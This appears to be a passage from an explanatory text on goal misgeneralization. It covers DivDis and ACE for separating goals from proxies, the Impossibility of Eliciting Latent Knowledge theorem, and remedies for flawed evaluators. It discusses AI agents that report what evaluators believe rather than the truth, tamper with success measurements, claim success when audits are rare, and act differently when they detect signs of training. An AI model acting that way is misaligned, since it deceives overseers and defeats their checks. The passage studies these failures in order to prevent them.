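Another approach, Lee and colleagues' DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate"), has the learner produce the rival goals itself. It needs labelled training data, in which goal and proxy may always coincide, and unlabelled examples from the situations where the model will be used.

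1. **Diversify.** Train a network with several output "heads", each of which gives its own answers. All heads must be right on the training data, but their answers on the unlabelled examples should be statistically independent.
2. **Disambiguate.** Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, ask a person for the right answers, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

For two heads with answers ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, the first step minimizes

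errors on the training data + λ × I(ŷ₁, ŷ₂),

where I is the mutual information between the answers on the unlabelled examples and λ sets its weight. The full method adds an optional term that stops a head from giving the same answer everywhere.

In one test, networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Every waterbird in the training pictures was in front of water and every landbird in front of land, so bird and background were fully aliased. The unlabelled pictures included all four combinations. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination each method handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately in the usual way. Using labels to choose the better of two such networks gave only 36.0%, so most of DivDis's gain came from making its heads disagree. On this task and a similar one with faces, DivDis did better with four labels than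 two other methods did with 128.

In the corridor, the designer could collect photographs from real buildings without checking which doors are green or where the addresses are. If some of the photographs show an address on a door that isn't green, the heads can separate the two rules, and a person needs to look at only a few photographs. The designer doesn't have to know the proxy or reward anything in the new corridors. But the photographs must still include distinguishing scenarios. If every building in them has carpet, nothing in the training pushes any head to treat carpet as a clue.

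DivDis also works best when the two concepts are unrelated in the unlabelled data, because it trains its heads to give independent answers. Suppose bird and background conflict in only 10% of the pictures. A perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier would then disagree on 10%. But if each head calls half the pictures waterbirds, independent answers disagree on 50%. The heads can reach 50% only by misclassifying some pictures where bird and background match. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a related method that looks for models that disagree as much as possible, which works best when the concepts always conflict.

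Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, made the amount of disagreement adjustable. ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most, and leaves the other examples alone. The designer sets a lower bound on the share of examples where the concepts conflict. Across six datasets, ACE did better than both earlier methods when this bound was correct and fairly close to the true share. With a bound of 50%, it did poorly when the true share was lower. The researchers can estimate the share from the model's loss on held-out data, but they chose the cut-off for this estimate knowing the right answers.

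When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they were promoting a remedy called ACE. They first trained an agent in the ordinary way, with the coin at the right-hand end, and then had it explore 50 levels with moved coins and no reward. ACE compared these levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one typical picture for each candidate and chose the coin. The agent then trained on that reward for another 100,000 steps.

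| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The improvement is clear, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. If a designer can move the coin in the generator, moving it during training is simpler than using ACE. ACE is more useful when someone has recordings of new situations but no way to score what happens in them.

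Heads can disagree even if none of them has learned the intended concept. Daniels and colleagues note that heads may disagree because of unrelated features, as long as they still do well on the training data. Training more heads may not help, since *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that the problems with these methods persist as the number of hypotheses grows. It also reports that using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Which algorithm is best depends on the unlabelled data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't need separate unlabelled data, which would help when none can be collected.

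### Looking inside and asking for help

A designer can also examine what a single model responds to. Lee and colleagues did this with pictures that combined a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle. Two heads of the model gave the same answer, but a visualization of the important regions showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose the right head from a single training picture.

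This works when the proxy occupies its own part of the image and a person recognizes it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) discusses a method that cuts images into segments and looks for recurring ones. The method would find a tag in the corner of an image, but not a slight blur over the whole of it.

A designer can train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a particular concept in the network's internal activity. But the probe's training examples can have the same aliases as the agent's. If the green door always has the address in those examples, a probe for "address" may detect green instead. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only accompany the concept. The designer should therefore choose the probe's examples as carefully as the agent's.

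If a proxy escapes all these checks, the agent can still avoid some failures by asking for help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests this for cases where no scenario available before deployment separates the goal from the proxy. It cites work by Trinh and colleagues in which an agent detects unfamiliar situations and can accept a lower reward to ask an expert what to do. If a correct delivery earns a reward of 1 and asking subtracts c, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of choosing the wrong door is greater than c.

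That chance is hard to estimate. An agent that has learned to take the green door may be confident in a corridor where the address is on the other door, because it has seen green doors and address labels thousands of times and only the combination is new. It might also ask an unnecessary question because the wallpaper is new. Disagreement between models could be a better trigger for asking. If one head follows the address and another follows colour, the agent can ask whenever they choose different doors. This again requires that one of the heads has learned the right concept and that the expert knows the answer.

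### When the proxy is the evaluator's approval

Experts do not always know the answer. Suppose the delivery agent must also report whether each parcel arrived undamaged, and an evaluator checks the report against a photograph. Let Y be +1 if the parcel is intact and −1 if it is damaged, E what the evaluator believes, and a the agent's report. The designer would like to pay (1 + aY)/2, but the evaluator can only reward reports that match the evaluator's own belief:

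r = (1 + aE) / 2.

This is exactly the reward for the proxy "report what the evaluator believes".

| Parcel | Photograph | Reward for the truth | Reward for what the evaluator believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Looks intact | 1 | 1 |
| Crushed | Looks crushed | 1 | 1 |
| Broken inside | Looks intact | 0 | 1 |

With doors, the designer could always find a scenario where the goal earned 1 and the proxy earned 0. Here, no parcel earns the goal more than the proxy, because the two earn the same when the evaluator is right and the proxy earns more when the evaluator is wrong.

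*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, turns this into a theorem. Its title refers to a problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021: how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its developers cannot observe. The theorem relies on these definitions:

- An answer is honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable, given what it observes.
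- An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it acts optimally in each of them.
- Training is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every training distribution.
- A second goal diverges substantially from the first if, in some other distribution, every policy that is best for the second does very badly by the first.
- A training strategy consists of the reward, the way of choosing data and the learning algorithm. It is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either.

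Now suppose the evaluator is always right in training but makes mistakes in some situation outside it. The proof has four steps.

1. In training, the truth and the evaluator's belief always match. "Report the truth" and "report what the evaluator believes" therefore have the same optimal policies, so training is ambiguous between them.
2. Consider an agent that reports the evaluator's belief perfectly in every possible situation. Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator.
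3. This agent is optimal in training, so a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce it.
4. Where the evaluator is mistaken, the agent repeats the mistake instead of giving the honest answer.

A second theorem covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training, meaning the agent can predict from its own observations that the evaluator will probably believe something false. For example, the agent may hear broken glass rattle in a box that looks fine in the photograph. If 5% of parcels are like this, honest reports receive an average reward of 0.95 and the proxy receives 1, so every robustly capable agent follows the proxy.

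Random mistakes do less harm. If an evaluator misreads one photograph in ten at random, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's belief is still the truth, so the agent earns 0.9 on average whether its goal is to report the truth or to match the evaluator's belief.

### How much the theorem rules out

The first theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how often. A method that produced an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000 would still be consistent with it. The proof is also short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. Developers who would accept either of two agents cannot be sure of getting the right one. The theorem is mainly useful for identifying what a solution must do, which is either to make training unambiguous or to make it favour honest agents for some reason other than their behaviour.

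To simplify the problem, Friedl and colleagues assume that questions ask only for the value of a variable, and that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They also assume that the evaluator reasons correctly from the visible evidence, which they themselves consider too optimistic. The theorem on learnable mistakes further assumes a single decision that affects only the reward. An agent that could tamper with the camera would not fit this assumption, but its ability to tamper is unlikely to make the designer's job easier.

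Some of the methods for finding unlisted proxies fail here. Suppose DivDis produces one head that reports the truth and another that reports what the evaluator believes. If the designer asks the evaluator to choose between the heads when they disagree, the evaluator will always choose the wrong one. Asking an expert for help fails for the same reason if the expert sees only the photograph.

### Using more than the agent's behaviour

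The theorem covers training that depends only on what the agent does, so Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. For example, a probe might detect that the agent represents a parcel as broken while reporting it intact. The designer would need to train the probe on parcels whose true condition is known, including some that fool the evaluator. Otherwise the probe may instead detect the agent's prediction that the evaluator will think the parcel is broken. And if the probe's output affects the reward, the probe becomes part of the evaluator, and the agent can learn to exploit its mistakes.

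Knowing how evaluations go wrong can also help. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a benchmark in which an AI system may tamper with the measurements of its own success. The measurements are always right in the trusted training data, but about 10% of cases in the untrusted data are fake successes. The researchers trained two heads to disagree on the untrusted data. They knew that tampering only ever makes a failure look like a success, so the head that predicts failure when the two disagree must be the one that tracks the real outcome. They could therefore choose a head without asking an evaluator.

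Daniels and colleagues measured how reliably each method gave real successes higher scores than fake ones, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. On a task about guarding a diamond in a vault, ACE came within 0.01 of the best method, which scored 0.985. On a task with written stories, it beat the basic methods but not the best one, which scored 0.961. Unlike ACE, that method relies on having several measurements. They therefore think ACE might still work against a system skilled enough to leave no traces of failed tampering.

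### Relying on the learner's bias

Developers may also hope that the learner finds honesty easier than predicting the evaluator's beliefs. To predict what the evaluator believes about a parcel, an agent may have to work out both what happened to it and what a photograph would hide, while reporting the truth requires only the first. But a language model may already be good at predicting what people believe, because it has learned from a lot of human writing. Neither argument is enough to tell which goal a given learner will pick up.

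The evaluator's mistakes can also outweigh a bias towards honesty. The earlier trade-off between the length of a rule and the errors it must correct gives a rough estimate of when. Suppose a rule that predicts the evaluator takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one that reports the truth, and the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in 1% of cases. Correcting those cases adds about 0.081 bits per example to the honest rule's description, so the proxy has the shorter total description after about 12,400 examples. More feedback of the same quality would then increase the proxy's advantage.

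### Letting the evaluator see more

The most direct remedy is to make hidden facts observable. Friedl and colleagues compare this to the discovery of Neptune, whose position astronomers could only infer until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the delivery example, an inspector could open the box. An agent that reports what the photograph suggests then earns 0 for every parcel that is broken inside, while an honest agent earns 1. An agent that reports what the inspector will find still earns as much as an honest one, but their reports now differ only when the inspector is also mistaken. The researchers doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

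If inspections are expensive, how the designer uses them matters. Suppose an inspector opens a random 10% of boxes, and the evaluator judges the rest from photographs. If a box's contents are broken but the photograph doesn't show it, reporting "broken" earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, while reporting "intact" earns it with probability 0.9. The honest report has a higher expected reward only if the inspector opens more than half of the boxes. IBM Research described models in much the same position, which learned to claim success when audits were rare.

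It is safer to train only on reports about boxes the inspector opens. The agent then gets a tenth as much feedback, but all of it is as good as the inspector's judgement. The designer must make sure that the agent cannot tell in advance which boxes the inspector will open. If those boxes had a red sticker, every box used in training would have one, and the agent could learn to tell the truth only about boxes with stickers.

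### Signs that a situation is training

The sticker is one example of a sign that a situation is part of training. A simulator may have unnaturally clean floors, parcel numbers that always start at 1, or a clock that never goes past a certain year. Let T be +1 where such a sign is present and −1 where it is absent. Since T is always +1 in training, the defining relation includes

I = T,

a product with only one letter. Multiplying by A gives A = AT, so the address is aliased with a rule that follows the address in training and goes to the other door everywhere else. The rule

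a = A(1 + T)/2 + B(1 − T)/2

also earns full reward. It follows the address in training and the green door in use. An agent doesn't need to understand what training is to learn this, because clean floors are a feature like any other.

The designer can treat each known sign as a factor and vary it. The generator can add dust, number parcels as the real depot does, and set the clock years ahead. Making real use resemble training can also help, for instance by keeping the same camera, resolution and instructions. If a sign appears equally often in training and real use, the agent can no longer use it to tell them apart.

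Some signs that the agent is in training are harder to remove, because they follow from the difference between training and real use. Real customers may react to the agent's actions in ways that no simulator reproduces. Training also cannot reward the agent for its behaviour in situations outside training. The designer can remove the known signs from a test and observe the agent, but if the agent can still tell the test from real use, n tests without a failure bound its failure rate only in tests.
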